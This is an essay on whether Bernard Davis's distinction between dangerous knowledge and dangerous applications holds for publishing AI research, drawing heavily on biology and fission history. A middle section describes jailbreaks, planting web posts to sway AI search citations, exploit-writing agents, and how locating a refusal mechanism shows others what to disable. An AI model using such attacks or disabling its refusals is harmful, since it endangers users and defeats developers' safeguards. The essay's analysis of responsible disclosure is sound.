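# Dangerous Knowledge and Dangerous Applications: Does Bernard Davis's Argument Hold for Publishing AI Research?

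## What did Bernard Davis argue, and why ask it of AI research?

In the 1970s, biologists argued over whether society should stop scientists from seeking or sharing knowledge that others could use to do harm. Bernard D. Davis (1916–1994), an American microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, held that society should restrict inherently dangerous research procedures and harmful uses of discoveries, but leave the search for basic knowledge free. A later paraphrase condenses his view into a contrast between "dangerous knowledge" and "dangerous applications". Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now face a version of the same question, because a paper on how an AI system fails can help both those who repair such systems and those who attack them.

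Davis became known in the late 1940s for a way of using penicillin to isolate mutant bacteria, according to *Bernard David Davis*, a memoir by his former colleague Maas (1999). He stepped down as department chair in 1968 and increasingly turned to disputes about science and society. Eight Harvard colleagues wrote in Harvard Medical School's *Bernard David Davis* that he called himself a gadfly, offended many people with his apparent tactlessness, and became notorious in 1976 for an article against affirmative action at the school.

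Davis (1986) collected about fifteen years of his essays in *Storm Over Biology* and added notes on how they had aged. His essays on dangerous knowledge date from 1976 to 1982. He developed the argument in the late 1970s and stated it most fully in the longest of these essays, "Fear of Progress in Biology", first published in 1982.

### Two disputes in biology

The first dispute concerned recombinant DNA. Biologists make it by splicing together genetic material from different organisms in a test tube, then copy it inside bacteria. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists warned publicly that the technique might create dangerous new microbes. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a board of citizens to consider whether Harvard should build a laboratory for the work.

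Davis thought the alarm was far out of proportion to the danger. He distinguished three risks: that an experiment would produce a harmful organism, that the organism would infect someone in the laboratory, and that it would then spread outside. He took the first two seriously, because a gut bacterium carrying a toxin gene could well make a laboratory worker ill. He thought the third very unlikely, because a microbe needs a whole set of genes adapted to one another in order to spread, and a block of foreign DNA would nearly always make it grow more slowly than its competitors. So he accepted laboratory precautions but opposed heavier regulation. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, whom Davis considered his most thoughtful opponent, feared that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms would have long-term consequences nobody could foresee.

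The second dispute was about the study of inherited differences in human behaviour, above all in intelligence. Opponents feared that its results would be used to excuse discrimination, as the Social Darwinists and the Nazis had used earlier misreadings of genetics. The critic George Steiner had recently suggested in a lecture that some findings in this area might be incompatible with justice, though he rejected a ban because he thought it would not work. By contrast, the *Nature* editorial "Truth at Any Price" (2 February 1978) held, as Davis reported it, that society was groping for a code to protect itself from dangerous knowledge, much as medicine had developed codes to protect experimental subjects.

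Davis sent a letter of protest, which *Nature* invited him to expand. It ran the following month as a guest editorial, "The Moralistic Fallacy". Davis argued that the medical comparison failed because medical codes limit what investigators may do to people, not what they may learn, even when the knowledge is painful to the patient. Researchers in behavioural genetics already worked under similar limits, since they could not mate people at will or move identical twins into different homes. But closing off a whole area of inquiry on moral grounds was, he wrote, "an illogical effort to derive an 'is' from an 'ought'". He called this the moralistic fallacy, the mirror image of the naturalistic fallacy, which derives an "ought" from an "is".

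The two sides also disagreed about the science and its politics. Davis believed that people differ genetically in behavioural traits and that population genetics had weakened racism by replacing the idea of fixed racial types with that of varied, overlapping populations. His critics expected the field's political history to repeat itself. Davis conceded that people could again misuse genetics to justify discrimination. Whichever side was right about what the research would show, whether anyone should forbid it is a separate question.

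### Three kinds of danger

In a 1976 paper, Davis distinguished objections to the methods of research from fear of the knowledge it might yield. By the time he wrote for a Nobel symposium published in 1978, he had divided the fear of knowledge in two, which gave him three categories with a different policy for each.

A *dangerous action* is research activity that can cause harm while someone is doing it. Davis accepted public regulation of these activities, such as licences and inspections for laboratories that handle radioactive material, and informed consent for participants in medical experiments. He acknowledged the hazards of his own field, where laboratory work with disease-causing microbes had led to more than four thousand recorded infections and several hundred deaths. He had himself fallen ill with tuberculosis in 1946 while preparing for research on it. His closing summary was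 less precise than his main argument. He wrote that outside regulation belongs to technological applications and not to research, but then named dangerous activities as a legitimate concern.

A *dangerous power* is a finding that gives people an ability they might later misuse. The public worried about the manipulation of human genes, fearing that if doctors learned to replace a defective gene, governments might use the same skill to design personalities. For such findings, Davis wanted to limit each use as it became foreseeable, without limiting discovery.

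*Disturbing knowledge* means findings that people fear because they might undermine moral or social beliefs. Davis would have restricted none of it. He argued that genetic differences exist whether or not anyone studies them, and that a policy based on a false picture of human nature will eventually fail. He also thought that societies create and keep revising their ideas of justice, so those ideas could adapt to whatever geneticists found. Of the three, he considered the demand to suppress disturbing knowledge the greatest long-run threat to the integrity of science.

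Of Davis's two disputes, the one over recombinant DNA was mainly about dangerous actions, and the one over behavioural genetics was mainly about disturbing knowledge. He also defended the freedom to discover dangerous powers, but he had no equally current case of these. He thought the worst feared uses of genetics were a long way off, because behaviour depends on a great many genes acting together and nobody had identified them.

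### Why he would not restrict the search for dangerous powers

Davis began from the claim that all knowledge is double-edged. People have been able to use discoveries for good or ill since they first had fire and cutting tools. This alone does not rule out a ban, because a power with some good uses may still do more harm than good, but it means that a ban has to be justified by weighing the two. Anyone who wants to forbid a piece of knowledge, Davis wrote in 1982, must give convincing evidence that "the probable peril outweighs the probable gain", and in his view no basic scientific knowledge had yet met that test. In a note he considered nuclear energy as a possible exception. He left the question open because its benefits and risks could only be weighed in the future, and he asked how anyone could have let physics advance but prevented that discovery. Some physicists did try to keep early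 results on fission out of print.

Davis's argument depends most on his next reason, that nobody can foresee the uses of a basic discovery. Michael Faraday, who worked out the principles of the electric generator, could not have predicted electronics. A better example came from Davis's own field. The American campaign against cancer produced little for its cost, he wrote, until recombinant DNA gave researchers a way to find the genes that release cancerous growth, and that technique had come out of obscure work on the genetics of bacteria. A committee that banned such work for fear of new microbes would have held back cancer research without knowing it. Davis borrowed a related point from the physicist Freeman Dyson, that the harm from allowing research falls on people who can be named, while the harm from forbidding it consists of discoveries that were never made, which have no legal standing.

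Davis's own forecasts support his claim that experts cannot predict where a discovery will lead. In 1970 he expected biologists to clone mammals soon, and he did not foresee recombinant DNA. By 1982 he thought that cloning adult mammals might be impossible for fundamental reasons. In 1996 researchers in Scotland cloned a sheep from an adult cell. These errors also weaken his reassurance about genetic engineering, since "that is still far off" is a forecast too.

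His third reason was that society can regulate applications even if it cannot identify dangerous knowledge in advance. He wanted earlier assessment of new technologies and more resistance to what he called the technological imperative, the pressure to go ahead with anything that can be built. He acknowledged that attempts to assess technologies in advance had met with very limited success, and that society would often be stopping harmful practices already under way. In 1982 he wrote that the real problem was whether corrective mechanisms could work fast enough now that errors did so much more harm. His main examples suited this argument. Gene therapy, for instance, needs doctors and consenting patients, so a regulator can inspect the people involved and stop the practice. This part of the argument would be much weaker for a technology that one person could use alone, at little cost and before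 anyone noticed.

His last reason was that curiosity and the drive to make better tools are too deep-seated for anyone to suppress permanently. He had made a version of this argument in 1970, when he said that other societies may decide differently and that the scientific method is open to all of them. Because his claim about curiosity concerns permanent suppression, it is compatible with a rule that delays a discovery by some years. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time.

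### The limits he put on his own argument

Davis's objection to restricting knowledge that might confer dangerous powers rested, he wrote, "not on any absolute ethical principle of freedom of inquiry" but on consequences. In the same passage he granted that forbidding a piece of knowledge would be very sensible if people could reliably foresee that its harm would predominate, but he saw nothing in the history of science to suggest that they could make such predictions about new insights into nature. Two years earlier he had been closer to the absolute view that short accounts of him tend to suggest, writing that scientists see freedom of inquiry as virtually an absolute because they know how often discoveries bring unexpected benefits.

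Because of this concession, a critic can disagree with Davis without rejecting his values. If people can predict the balance of harm and benefit with some confidence for a particular kind of research, Davis's own reasoning favours restricting it. His case rests on the empirical assumption that people forecast this balance badly, which could be true for bacterial genetics but not for other research.

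In return for their freedom, Davis also gave scientists a special moral obligation to point out possibly harmful applications as soon as these become visible, because scientists are closest to new knowledge. Society at large would then decide whether a technology might go forward. Davis did not want scientists to decide this themselves, because he thought nothing would alienate the public more than a priesthood of experts ruling on what people may do. In 1976 he added that society must find ways to protect professionals who speak up against an employer's interest.

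His views on conjectural hazards are harder to reconcile with this duty. When nobody yet knew whether a line of research was dangerous, Davis wanted experts to first discuss every scenario privately, without the press, and discard those that didn't hold up. The public and its representatives would then join in deciding what balance of risk and benefit to accept. He compared the scientist to a doctor, who would not tell a patient that the possible diagnoses ranged from neuritis to cancer. He thought molecular biologists in the recombinant DNA affair had caused a damaging scare by going public before they consulted specialists in epidemics.

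The evidence he gave for this is mixed. The Cambridge citizens' board heard nearly one hundred hours of testimony and reached a conclusion he called sensible, which suggests that lay people can handle an unsettled technical argument. But Davis put the outcome down partly to luck, since the mayor had wanted a more ideological board. His scheme also has scientists decide when a hazard is no longer conjectural, so that the duty to warn replaces the duty to deliberate quietly. Critics of the period disputed scientists' right to make that decision.

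### AI models and three kinds of research on them

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. A training process automatically adjusts the weights, using huge amounts of text and other data, until the model produces the kind of output its developers want. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further to change its behaviour. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse, turn customers away and fix faults. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot repair or recall them all.

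Much research on these systems carries very little risk. Davis's question arises for work that could help someone do damage, and three kinds of such work come up often.

An *attack method* is a technique for making an AI system fail or misbehave, or for using one to attack others. One example is the jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse. Other methods act on the model indirectly. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can influence the sources that AI search tools cite by planting posts on public websites. The researchers published their measurements because firms already sell this service, because defenders would gain more from them than manipulators would, and because platforms and policymakers could not otherwise judge how serious the problem is. They withheld the templates for generating the posts.

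A *dangerous-capability result* is evidence that an AI system can do something harmful, such as find exploitable flaws in software or help with a weapon. Even if the result contains no instructions, an attacker can learn from it that an attempt is worth the trouble. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could write working attacks, including attacks on software flaws that were not yet public. The researchers reported the flaws privately and released anonymised outcomes and aggregate analyses. They withheld the targets, the attack instructions, the repairs and the raw records of what the agents did, which they acknowledged limits how far other researchers can rerun the work.

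*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model and how that produces its behaviour. It belongs with research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. Of the three kinds, it looks most like the basic science Davis had in mind. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that if researchers locate the mechanism by which a model refuses dangerous requests, they have also shown others what to disable.

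In Davis's categories, nearly all of this research is into dangerous powers. Some of it also involves dangerous actions. Testing an AI agent that can break into computers may do real damage if the agent reaches a real network, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recommends isolated environments for testing any model able to sabotage critical infrastructure on its own. Disturbing knowledge is hardly at issue. People who would withhold a jailbreak do not fear that it will unsettle their moral beliefs, and they do not deny that it works. Davis's best-known idea, the moralistic fallacy, therefore hardly applies to them, so a reply based on Davis has to rely on his argument about dangerous powers.

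That argument assumes that knowledge can be told apart from its application, but AI research often produces things that are a bit of both. The same work on offensive security says that researchers should not openly release a model capable of such sabotage. A set of weights is the capability itself, ready to run, rather than a description of how to build it, so publishing it is closer to posting a live culture to every reader than to printing a paper on bacterial genetics. The distinction can also be used to defend work that people have good reason to question. Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* recounts how researchers objected to a 2019 article on training algorithms to detect the faces of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China. The publisher, Wiley, defended the article by saying that it dealt with a technology and not its application. Davis might have replied that an algorithm built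 to pick out one ethnic group is already an application, but his essays give no rule for deciding where knowledge becomes application.

### Studying something and publishing it

Davis asked whether society should limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge or only the applications of that knowledge. Publication comes between the two, but he rarely treated it as a separate decision, and for a university biologist in the 1970s it hardly was one. He even based his trust in scientists on publication, because their findings aren't accepted until other people have scrutinised and verified them.

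But a researcher can accept all of Davis's reasons for seeking knowledge and still withhold a particular result. His main argument, the one from foresight, is strongest before the work begins, when nobody knows what it will find. Afterwards, the researcher can test the result, see how much skill it takes to use, and check whether a fix exists. Predictions about one known result are still uncertain, but they are much better than predictions about a whole field. The benefits of publishing it, however, remain as hard to foresee as Davis said, because they depend on readers the researcher has never met. A result that nobody else can check may also be wrong.

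People have argued for drawing this line in AI for some years. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) brought the older debate about off-limits knowledge to the field and discussed rules for sharing information, risk assessments before publication and technical restrictions. Recent papers on computer security often explain the decision to publish. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of AI tools for producing and sharing reports on cyber threats, defends the decisions to conduct the research and to publish it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces how developers use AI models with publicly known security flaws. In a separate statement headed "Decision to publish", it argues that the benefits outweigh the harms because it describes the risky patterns in general terms and includes no working attack code.

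The interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws the same distinction. It argues that the field's potential for harm as well as benefit does not justify restricting the research, which is almost exactly Davis's position. But it also advises researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and in some cases to withhold them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets out a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks, applies the distinction within a single publication. It separates information that "merely documents a weakness" from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone would need to exploit it. A paper may contain both kinds, in which case its writers can publish the first and withhold the second.

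Practice is much less settled than these statements suggest. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on AI agents built to attack computer systems. Half had released their code or prompts. Papers that acknowledged that their work could help attackers released material more often (19 of 31) than papers that did not (8 of 23). These numbers are small, and researchers who plan to release something may feel more need to discuss the risk. Only 8 of the 54 papers took a specific protective step, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders advice tailored to AI-driven attacks.

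## Does Davis's argument hold up in its own field?

Davis never set out his case for leaving people free to discover dangerous powers as a formal argument, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. People can turn almost any basic discovery to good or harmful use.
2. At the time when society would have to forbid a line of research, nobody can reliably foresee whether the good or the harm will predominate.
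3. Society should forbid knowledge only on convincing evidence that its probable harm exceeds its probable gain.
4. Society can restrict harmful uses as they come into view.
5. Nobody can suppress a discovery for good, because curiosity persists and other countries may allow the work.

Conclusion: society should regulate the uses of dangerous powers and leave the search for them free.

Davis's opponents attacked his claims about foresight and control, but did not seriously deny that discoveries can be used for both good and harm. The rule about evidence drew less attention, though it often decides the outcome.

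### Harm, gain and the burden of proof

That rule is an inequality. Let $H$ be the expected harm from a piece of knowledge (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added up) and $G$ the expected gain. Society should restrict the knowledge only if

$$H > G.$$

The premises about control and suppression change the terms. Suppose that misuse would do expected damage $M$ if nobody tried to prevent it, and that laws and other controls prevent a share $c$ of this, so that $H = (1-c)M$. Suppose also that someone else will make the discovery anyway with probability $r$, and that a ban costs $B$ in enforcement and in harmless work it blocks. A ban is then worthwhile only if

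$$(1-r)\,[(1-c)M - G] > B.$$

Effective control lowers the harm, so weighing harm against benefit already accounts for Davis's confidence in regulation, which isn't a separate reason. If others would rediscover the knowledge anyway, a ban prevents less harm and gives up less benefit, in the same proportion, at least if the same people end up with the knowledge. Rediscovery can therefore make a ban pointless, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is good to have.

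People can rarely put numbers on the harm or the gain, so the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Say that informed people's estimates of the harm range from 1 to 100 on a common scale, and their estimates of the gain range from 5 to 80. If critics have to prove that harm exceeds gain, they fail because the harm could be as low as 1 and the gain as high as 80, and the research goes ahead. If researchers have to prove that gain exceeds harm, they fail on the same evidence because the gain could be as low as 5 and the harm as high as 100, and the research stops.

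Davis put the burden of proof on the critics. In 1970, discussing a proposal to slow science as a whole, he thought it reasonable to assume "until proved otherwise" that research would help solve problems faster than it added to them. He argued from the record that, although nobody can promise that a particular project will be useful, the research scientists choose to do in a lively field regularly has been. That base rate seems a good one for ordinary research. It is much less informative about rare disasters, because a few decades of safe work in a field would look about the same whether the yearly chance of catastrophe was zero or one in a thousand.

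In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stich (1978) considered a rule with the opposite burden of proof: stop any activity unless we know with considerable assurance that it is very unlikely to end in disaster. He thought the rule had some appeal after recent technological accidents, but pointed out that it ignores benefits. He was more critical of the cruder view that any possibility of catastrophe justifies a ban. Failing to do the research might also end in catastrophe, for instance if the climate changed and nobody knew how to alter crops quickly enough to prevent famine. Stich also described a compromise that protects inquiry unless the net harm passes some threshold. In the notation above, it restricts research only if $H - G > t$, where $t$ is the net harm people will accept for the sake of free inquiry.

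Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of an accident. Stich noted that a recombinant microbe can cause an epidemic only if someone makes a harmful strain and that strain escapes, survives outside the laboratory, and outcompetes the microbes already there. Researchers can measure escape and survival fairly directly, and the product of those two probabilities is an upper limit on the risk of an epidemic. Davis reasoned similarly, citing a deliberately weakened strain of which fewer than one cell in a hundred million survived a day under conditions like those in the gut. He has been right so far, because recombinant bacteria have become routine without causing an epidemic. He was willing to forecast accidents, which depend on biology that specialists already understand, but was sceptical about foreseeing uses, which depend on later inventions and on people's intentions.

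### How far the appeal to consequences protects Davis

Stich's best-known target was the claim that scientists should have full and unqualified freedom of inquiry. He dismissed it with examples, such as that it would let a researcher study the effects of bomb-grade plutonium on preschool children. He added that defenders of recombinant DNA research rarely made this claim, and that opponents of the research seemed to attribute it to them so that they could refute it. Davis also called the claim a false formulation. The plutonium example doesn't refute his own argument, because he accepted limits on dangerous actions and defended inquiry by its consequences.

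But an appeal to consequences needs its own defence. Stich imagined a policy that saves 100,000 people and kills 1,000 others who would have lived without it. Many people feel uneasy about this policy, and more so if it kills 50,000. They seem to think the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, which would change the test to $wH > G$ with a weight $w$ above 1. Davis instead asked for an ethics of research that gave more weight to society's right to be helped.

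Stich favoured giving harm some extra weight in many moral decisions, but found no clear way to apply this to recombinant DNA. To say that an act harms someone, we need to know how that person would have fared in the normal course of events. If the normal course is to do the research, a ban harms the patients whom the research would have saved. If the normal course is not to do it, a ban harms nobody, and the research harms anyone who dies because of it. We can't tell from the facts which course to treat as normal. Davis's test therefore survives this objection only because the alternative is unworkable, which is a weaker defence than he would have liked.

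### Withholding a fact and withholding a method

The moralistic fallacy does not appear in the five premises because Davis aimed that charge at people who would block disturbing knowledge. The charge is strong against them, because blocking a study doesn't change the facts. Someone who forbids the study and then treats the comfortable answer as established is relying on what they morally want to be true instead of on evidence.

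Even in Davis's own field, the charge of confusing "is" with "ought" doesn't apply to every opponent. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent thought that a false belief in innate equality might hold a society together well enough to outweigh the harm from badly designed schools, much as the Hopi rain dance may have helped the community without helping its crops. Stent was arguing about consequences, and Davis answered him on those terms. He replied that a science-based society will test any claim that can be tested, so the myth would produce quarrels instead of cohesion.

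The philosopher Philip Kitcher later gave a stronger argument of this kind, in "An Argument About Free Inquiry" (1997) and *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He considered research into whether a disadvantaged group is less suited to certain roles. In a prejudiced society, people will accept evidence for that conclusion more readily than they should, and the group will suffer for it. Evidence against it will do little to reduce the prejudice. The likely harm is therefore large and the likely gain small, whatever the truth is. Kitcher concluded that researchers can have a moral duty not to take up such questions, though he opposed a legal ban, which he thought would make matters worse. If he is right about the bias, people can sometimes foresee the balance of harm and benefit for disturbing knowledge, the category in which Davis would have restricted nothing. But it is far from certain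 that he is right, because the bias depends on the society and on how strong its prejudices are.

The charge does not apply to dangerous powers, in biology or in AI. A virologist may withhold a procedure for making a virus spread more easily because the procedure works. Davis liked to say that scientists reveal reality and do not create it, but this is less reassuring about methods. The chemistry of a poison already existed, but a would-be poisoner could not use it until he learned the steps. Withholding the steps makes poisoning harder without denying any fact, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the inequality.

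### Sinsheimer's case for restraint

Sinsheimer, Davis's most thoughtful opponent, agreed with much of his argument. In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* (1976), he thought it might be wisest to leave the ends of research alone, with a few exceptions, since people are not wise enough to know what they do not want to know. But he rejected the view that scientists discover things and society decides what to do with them. Society, he wrote, lacked "both the means and the will" to stop harmful uses, because it quickly adopted almost anything that pleased people, made a profit or seemed to strengthen national defence. He also doubted that science would thrive in a society with enough control to stop such uses, so regulating them effectively could itself damage science.

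Sinsheimer's best example was research on cheaper ways to separate isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in mass. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations mostly use fuel enriched to a few per cent, and bombs need far more, so a simpler method of enrichment helps produce both. He predicted "slightly cheaper power, far easier bombs". The foresight premise looks weak here, because the researchers know what the method is for, fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, and the harm is enormous. Other benefits, such as isotopes for medical scans, don't obviously outweigh that harm.

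Davis could reply that this is technology, not basic science, and that he never claimed the same freedom for technology. That is fair, but it narrows his conclusion, because much research has a known purpose. The philosopher Hans Jonas attacked the distinction itself in "Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest" (1976). He argued that science had earned its freedom when knowing was separate from doing, but that modern experimenters act on the world to know it, depend on advanced technology, and take many of their problems from practical goals. He concluded that scientists could no longer claim moral immunity for pure theory. His description fits recombinant DNA well, since the method for studying a gene is also a method for putting it to work. Discoveries can still differ in how close they are to use, and Davis's argument requires only that difference of degree. However, the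 argument then gets weaker as a discovery gets closer to use, and there is no sharp line at which it stops applying.

Sinsheimer's three other examples vary in quality. He feared that contact with a more advanced alien civilisation would crush the human spirit, which is a worry about disturbing knowledge. He questioned research meant to keep people young for as long as possible, though many people would count its success as a gain. His third example was a simple way to choose a child's sex, which might unbalance the population. This worry has been tested in practice, because parents in several Asian countries used ultrasound scans and abortion to have sons. By around 2010, about 118 boys were born in China for every 100 girls, compared with a normal ratio of about 105. South Korea forbade doctors to reveal the sex of a foetus in 1987, but its ratio still climbed to about 116 in 1990 and did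 not return to normal until the late 2000s.

Sinsheimer was right about this harm and about the weakness of controls. Davis had foreseen the imbalance too, in 1970, but expected society to adapt to it fairly easily. Yet the harm came through ultrasound, a general medical tool, so restricting research on sex selection would not have prevented it, and restricting ultrasound would have done far more harm than good.

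Two years later Sinsheimer (1978), in *The Presumptions of Science*, replaced "forbidden" knowledge with "inopportune" knowledge, which would do harm if it arrived at the wrong stage of a society's development. This idea avoids the premise that nobody can suppress a discovery for good, because it requires only that discoveries come in a better order. He had already suggested that the ability to predict problems should not get far ahead of the ability to do something about them, and asked what use it is to predict a genetic disease that no one can treat.

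Like Sinsheimer, the biologist Baltimore (1978) gave society a say over the timing of research. He argued in *Limiting science* that society must determine the pace of basic research but should not prescribe its directions, because basic science works well only if scientists choose their own problems. Sinsheimer's proposal requires someone to choose directions, since it means advancing one field while another waits. Baltimore did accept limits on dangerous actions, having signed the 1974 letter on the hazards of recombinant DNA. He also conceded that basic biology had yet to have a major impact on preventing and treating disease, so the gains on his side of the inequality were still largely prospective in 1978.

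Sinsheimer had said that inquiry should not run too far ahead of our perception of its consequences. Davis reversed the maxim, replying that limits on research should not run too far ahead of our perception of its hazards. This reply mostly moves the burden of proof back to those who want limits.

Stich offered a better one, arguing that it is odd to give up on society's ability to stop monstrous uses yet trust it to enforce a ban on promising research. This works against anyone who thinks institutions are equally weak everywhere. But research may be easier to control than its applications, for example if it needs public grants and a few specialised laboratories while the finished technique needs neither. Stich also saw no evidence that society adopts whatever is technically possible, because nobody breeds people the way farmers breed cattle. He was too generous to society here, since American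 states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century.

### What became of Davis's forecasts

Davis made enough predictions about genetics that his views on foresight and control can be tested against later events. In 1982 he doubted that adult mammals could be cloned, because recent work suggested that cells change some of their genes as they specialise. If so, he told a congressional committee, human cloning would lose both its interest and its threat. In 1996 Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues cloned Dolly the sheep from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe. It took 277 attempts to get one lamb, but her birth showed that the fundamental barrier Davis suspected did not exist.

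The benefits were no easier to predict. Dolly showed that an egg could reset the nucleus of an adult cell. Ten years later, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka reset adult mouse cells with four genes and no egg, which gave medical researchers a new source of stem cells. Davis had warned in 1978 that a ban on all research that might bring cloning closer would block valuable cell biology, and he was right. He had also doubted, in 1970, that anyone could fully enforce a ban on human cloning. Many countries have since banned it, and no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

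Davis's record on gene therapy is mixed. He admitted in 1986 that in 1970 he had not imagined how close it would come within fifteen years. His 1983 forecast that it would succeed first with blood-forming cells, within a few years, was much better. In 1990 American doctors put a working gene into the white blood cells of a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. He thought the prospects were much poorer for cells in organised tissue, but in 2017 US regulators approved a gene therapy, injected under the retina, for a form of inherited blindness. His main reassurance, that nobody would soon engineer personalities, has held up for the reason he gave, which is that so many genes are involved.

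Davis's reassurance about embryos did not hold. In 1983 he argued that damaging even one child in a thousand would be intolerable, and that this risk would deter responsible investigators from altering human embryos for a long time. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. Most scientists in the field condemned him, so Davis was arguably right about responsible investigators, but one irresponsible scientist was enough to bring about the births. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, but by then the children had been born with genetic changes they could pass on. Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee of the meeting where He presented the work, called it a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

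He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies is the best single test of Davis's argument. He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, which other scientists had developed from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. Nobody studying odd repeated sequences in microbes in the early 1990s could have foreseen edited babies. Recombinant DNA had a similar origin. Stich noted that it depended on restriction enzymes, which are bacterial proteins that cut DNA, and that biologists had regarded research on them as a rather dull backwater. A committee would have had to shut down much of molecular biology to prevent either technique.

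By 2015, though, many scientists did foresee edited babies and said publicly that creating them would be irresponsible. Foresight improved a great deal as the work got closer to use, but control still failed. Even so, withholding CRISPR at that point would almost certainly not have been justified. The same tool has since given doctors a treatment for sickle cell disease, and the known misuse affected three children. Davis's conclusion holds in this case because the gains were so large, but his premise about control is much weaker.

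Davis had allowed for failures like this. If society banned human cloning, he wrote in the 1970s, "an occasional violation would not shake the heavens". This is sensible for an abuse that produces one child at a time, but it shows that his argument depends heavily on how much harm the worst single violation could do.

### Misuse by a few people

Davis was confident about genetic engineering partly because the misuser he imagined was a tyrant who wanted to redesign a population. Such a tyrant would need the population's cooperation over many years, and could use propaganda or selective breeding instead. In 1970 Davis also considered a virus that would secretly infect people with chosen genes. He thought such a weapon too unrealistic to guide policy, but added that even the remote possibility of "handing viral toys to Dr. Strangelove" would require vigilance.

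Later philosophers took that possibility more seriously. *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge*, by Douglas and Savulescu, discussed the design and construction of organisms to order. They considered misuse of the resulting knowledge, for instance by terrorists or in war, the most important ethical issue in the field. Ethicists had mostly asked how scientists obtain knowledge, e.g. whether their subjects have consented. Douglas and Savulescu wanted them also to ask what kinds of knowledge scientists should seek and spread. That extends ethical scrutiny from what investigators may do to what they may learn, two questions Davis had kept separate.

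Who might misuse the research affects the inequality. If a small group can do great damage with a published method, the expected damage $M$ rises, and the share $c$ that controls can prevent probably falls, because there is no clinic to inspect and the first violation may be the disaster. The premise about foresight is also weaker here, because a method for making a dangerous virus more contagious has one obvious harmful use from the start, even if nobody can list all its uses. Unforeseen benefits may still outweigh that harm, and Davis was right that people tend to underrate such benefits. But they would have to be very large, and the general record of scientific progress he cites gives little evidence either way.

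Someone would also have to decide which knowledge to discourage. *Whose ethics of knowledge?*, a 2012 reply to the proposal, objected that putting it into practice raises serious problems of justice, both in how the decisions are made and in their results, and suggested that the proposed remedy could itself be alarming. The objection is strongest against a standing body with power over whole fields, which would have to make the early, general forecasts that Davis thought impossible. It is weaker against a decision about a particular method whose dangerous use is already plain.

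## What happened when physicists and biologists held findings back?

Since the 1930s, scientists have several times had to decide whether to publish a particular result when its dangerous use was already clear. The first was nuclear fission. Davis named it as a possible exception to his argument, but asked how physicists could have stopped before discovering it.

### Could physics have stopped short of fission?

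The discovery of fission almost certainly couldn't have been prevented, because nobody was looking for it. In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were trying to identify the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei. They expected elements close to uranium but found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Hahn's former collaborator Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. Preventing the discovery would have meant banning most of neutron physics before there was any reason to fear it.

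Within weeks of Hahn and Strassmann's publication in January 1939, physicists could better foresee how fission might be used. If each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and saw the danger at once. A narrower version of Davis's question is therefore whether physicists could have kept the next few measurements to themselves.

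On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who he guessed would be looking for the extra neutrons from fission, and raised the possibility of not publishing. In Szilard's account, Fermi, by then at Columbia University, called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. In March two teams at Columbia found the neutrons, sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, and asked the editor to delay publication.

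Joliot-Curie's group published its own detection of the neutrons on 18 March. After a second appeal from America, the group cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. The Columbia papers appeared in April. On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate suggested that a chain reaction was feasible. Physicists in Göttingen alerted the education ministry in Berlin, and on 24 April two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the prospect of a new explosive.

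The Paris papers probably sped up official German interest. But physicists in France, the United States and the Soviet Union all detected the neutrons within a few months of each other, and German laboratories could have done so too. Szilard's agreement would most likely have delayed that interest by only months.

A more successful arrangement came in 1940. That June two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium, and scientists in Britain, which was already at war, protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then organising a committee under the US National Research Council. Journal editors sent it their papers on uranium, and it advised them which to hold. The committee had no legal power, but physicists who waited didn't lose credit for their discoveries, because journals recorded when each paper arrived and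 published the papers after the war. The first papers on plutonium reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941 and appeared in 1946.

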